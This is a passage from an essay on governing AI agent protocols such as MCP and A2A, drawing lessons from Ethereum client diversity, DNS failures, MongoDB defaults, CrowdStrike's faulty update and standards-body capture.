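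If the same holds for agents, committees will probably be slowest on shopping and payments, where Google and OpenAI already have competing protocols. An audit log format should be easier to agree on, because few companies make money from keeping their logs incompatible. That may change once security companies have sold enough gateways with their own log formats, which is a reason to standardize the logs soon.

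### Several implementations of one protocol

Agents can share a protocol without running the same code. The IETF won't promote a specification to its highest level until at least two independent implementations work with each other, though many widely used specifications never reach that level. This rule tests whether independent developers can follow the specification. It limits shared failures only if at least two of the implementations are widely used.

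The cryptocurrency network Ethereum has tried this for years. Its computers follow one specification, but separate teams have written the software, called clients, in different programming languages. Validators, who put up a deposit to take part, vote on each new block of transactions, and a block becomes final once validators with two thirds of the deposits support it. The effect of a faulty client therefore depends on its share of the votes:

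- Below one third, the other clients can still make blocks final.
- Above one third, blocks stop becoming final until somebody repairs the client or enough of its users switch.
- Above two thirds, the client could make an invalid block final, and the validators with correct software would be outvoted.

In December 2025 a fault in Prysm, a client used by about a fifth of validators, overloaded the computers running it. The network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks and participation fell to about 75%, but blocks kept becoming final. Variety helped less in May 2023, when the same unusual messages caused problems for both Prysm and another client, Teku. Validators using those two clients had more than a third of the votes, so blocks stopped becoming final for about 25 minutes one day and more than an hour the next. Other clients, notably Lighthouse, kept adding blocks, and most users could still make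 payments.

Running a variety of clients did not prevent a failure on Holesky, an Ethereum test network, in February 2025. Three of the most popular clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong address for the contract that handles deposits, so they accepted a block they should have rejected. Two less popular clients, Erigon and Reth, rejected it. The network took about two weeks to recover. Separate teams had made the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's students did. No real money was at risk, because Ethereum's developers try upgrades on test networks first.

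Agents don't vote as validators do, so a faulty SDK can do harm however few agents use it. But as with Ethereum clients, a second implementation needs a large share of the users before it helps much, and Ethereum's supporters have spent years persuading validators to leave the most popular clients. MCP has several official SDKs, but developers mostly choose the one for their programming language, and one project maintains them all. A second Python SDK from an unrelated team would probably add more protection than another official SDK in a language that few people use. AAIF's members are the obvious candidates to pay for it.

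Having several implementations of a standard doesn't protect against a flaw in the standard itself. The domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into network addresses, has run on several independent programs for decades. In 2003 the European network organization RIPE NCC moved its root server, one of the 13 at the top of the system, to a program written from scratch so that the root servers wouldn't all depend on the same software. But in 2024 researchers in Germany disclosed KeyTrap, an attack in which one message could keep a DNS resolver busy for up to 16 hours. It worked on all the popular resolvers that check digital signatures, because they followed the standard's instruction to keep trying keys and signatures until one combination worked.

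DNS software makers had fixes ready when the researchers announced the attack because they had worked on them together in secret. MCP's security policy calls for similar coordination among the maintainers of its official SDKs. AAIF could extend this to the maintainers of independent SDKs and to the companies that run the largest servers and assistants. They would need warning about a flaw in the specification as much as the official maintainers would.

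### Tests, defaults and dates

A conformance test sends sample messages to an implementation and checks how it responds. Both MCP and A2A have test suites. Tests are particularly good at catching cases where developers overlooked a rule. For example, a test that sent requests from a forbidden website would have revealed that four official MCP SDKs didn't check where requests came from.

Tests can't show whether a protocol's rule is safe, and developers may stop looking for problems once their software passes. Tests also have to be updated as the protocol changes, and Lane's check of A2A agent cards wasn't fully up to date.

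AAIF could use its control of the protocols' names to encourage companies to pass the tests. The Linux Foundation already does this with Kubernetes, the software for running programs across many computers. Since 2017, companies have had to pass a conformance test to sell a "Certified Kubernetes" product, and they must certify newer versions regularly to keep the label. A similar label for MCP could be limited to servers that require a login before a tool spends money or reveals private data. Nobody would need the label to use MCP, but an assistant could be set to make purchases only through servers that have it.

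Changing a default is easier than certification and reaches developers who have never heard of AAIF, but it mostly protects new installations. In January 2017, attackers wiped tens of thousands of MongoDB databases whose owners had left them on the internet without a password. Later that year, MongoDB made every new installation accept connections only from its own computer unless the owner changed the setting. In 2020, an attacker still left ransom notes on almost 23,000 exposed databases. MCP is young, and most of the servers that will use it haven't been set up yet, so a safer default would cover a much larger share of them if it were introduced now rather than in five years.

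An update can also make a shared component fail, so it helps to release updates in stages. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' computers, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, too late for those machines. It has since released such updates in stages. If the maker of an SDK sent an update to ten agents on Monday, 100 on Tuesday and the other 890 on Wednesday, a fault that appeared within hours would stop ten agents instead of 1,000.

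When an update repairs a flaw that attackers already use, staging would leave 890 agents exposed for two extra days. It also wouldn't catch malicious code that steals credentials without disrupting anything, as the worm on PyPI tried to do. A release candidate, like the one for MCP's July version, serves a similar purpose for changes to the specification.

Retirement dates work when the companies that must enforce them agree in advance. For years, DNS resolvers worked around servers that mishandled an extension from 1999, which made the resolvers slower and more complicated. No company wanted to stop first, because its customers would lose access to some websites and blame it. The makers of the main DNS programs and large operators, including Google and Cloudflare, chose February 1, 2019 as "DNS flag day" and set up a website where owners could test their domains beforehand. They began removing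 the workarounds that day, with little disruption.

MCP's deprecation policy doesn't oblige anyone to stop using a feature. Assistant makers could agree on a flag day, after which their assistants would refuse to connect to tools that take payments without a login. Only a handful of companies would need to agree, and all of them could meet through AAIF. They would have to be careful about competition law, but an agreement to refuse unsafe connections is easier to defend if the test is public and any seller can pass it.

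### Capture, frozen designs and voluntary rules

Companies can take over a supposedly neutral standards body. In 1980 the US National Fire Protection Association was about to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code, which many local governments adopt as law. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association, attend its annual meeting and vote against the change, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic pipe maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law applied to the scheme.

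Nobody could take over MCP just by buying memberships, because AAIF's members don't vote on the specification. Companies are more likely to gain influence by doing the work. A company that pays ten engineers to work on a protocol full time will shape it more than a hundred companies that each send someone to a monthly call. The IETF has this problem too, because its participants officially take part as individuals but mostly work for companies or other organizations. Published discussions and independent implementations make it harder to slip in a rule that favors one company, but people outside the software industry, such as restaurant owners, are unlikely to read the discussions.

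Safeguards are easier to adopt when influence is somewhat concentrated, as when four browser makers retired early versions of TLS. But the companies best able to enforce a login rule also have the most to gain from shaping it. They might, for instance, accept only credentials they issue themselves. AAIF could reduce this danger by writing the rule to require a choice of credential providers.

Standards can also come too early. If a formal body had approved MCP's original design in 2025, developers might still have to use sessions, and many companies would have objected to removing them so soon after building equipment around them. At the July meeting, Grace Rachmany asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework. Stephen Farrell, an internet security researcher, wanted the group to wait until someone had shown that agents could safely pass complicated permissions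 to each other.

Waiting is also risky, because unsafe habits spread in the meantime. The best compromise is probably to standardize small parts that agents will need whatever else changes, such as a task identifier, an audit record and a signed statement of who may spend what. The message formats around them can keep changing. Trammell argued for this approach when he asked for a "minimum viable set of primitives."

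Even a good standard binds only those who choose to follow it. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, describes an IETF group writing a format for publishers to state how AI systems may use their work. The format can't prevent or detect a company ignoring those wishes. A second group is developing a way for automated visitors to prove who they are, so that websites can at least turn away visitors that don't identify themselves.

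For agents, too, a voluntary rule has more effect if others can check who follows it and refuse to deal with those who don't. A criminal's agent won't obey a rule about spending limits, but it can't spend much if suppliers reject orders without valid credentials. Large buyers could also require a standard in their contracts, as governments did with OSI. The OSI effort failed largely because the products weren't good enough, so a buyer should first check that several suppliers have software that passes the standard's tests.
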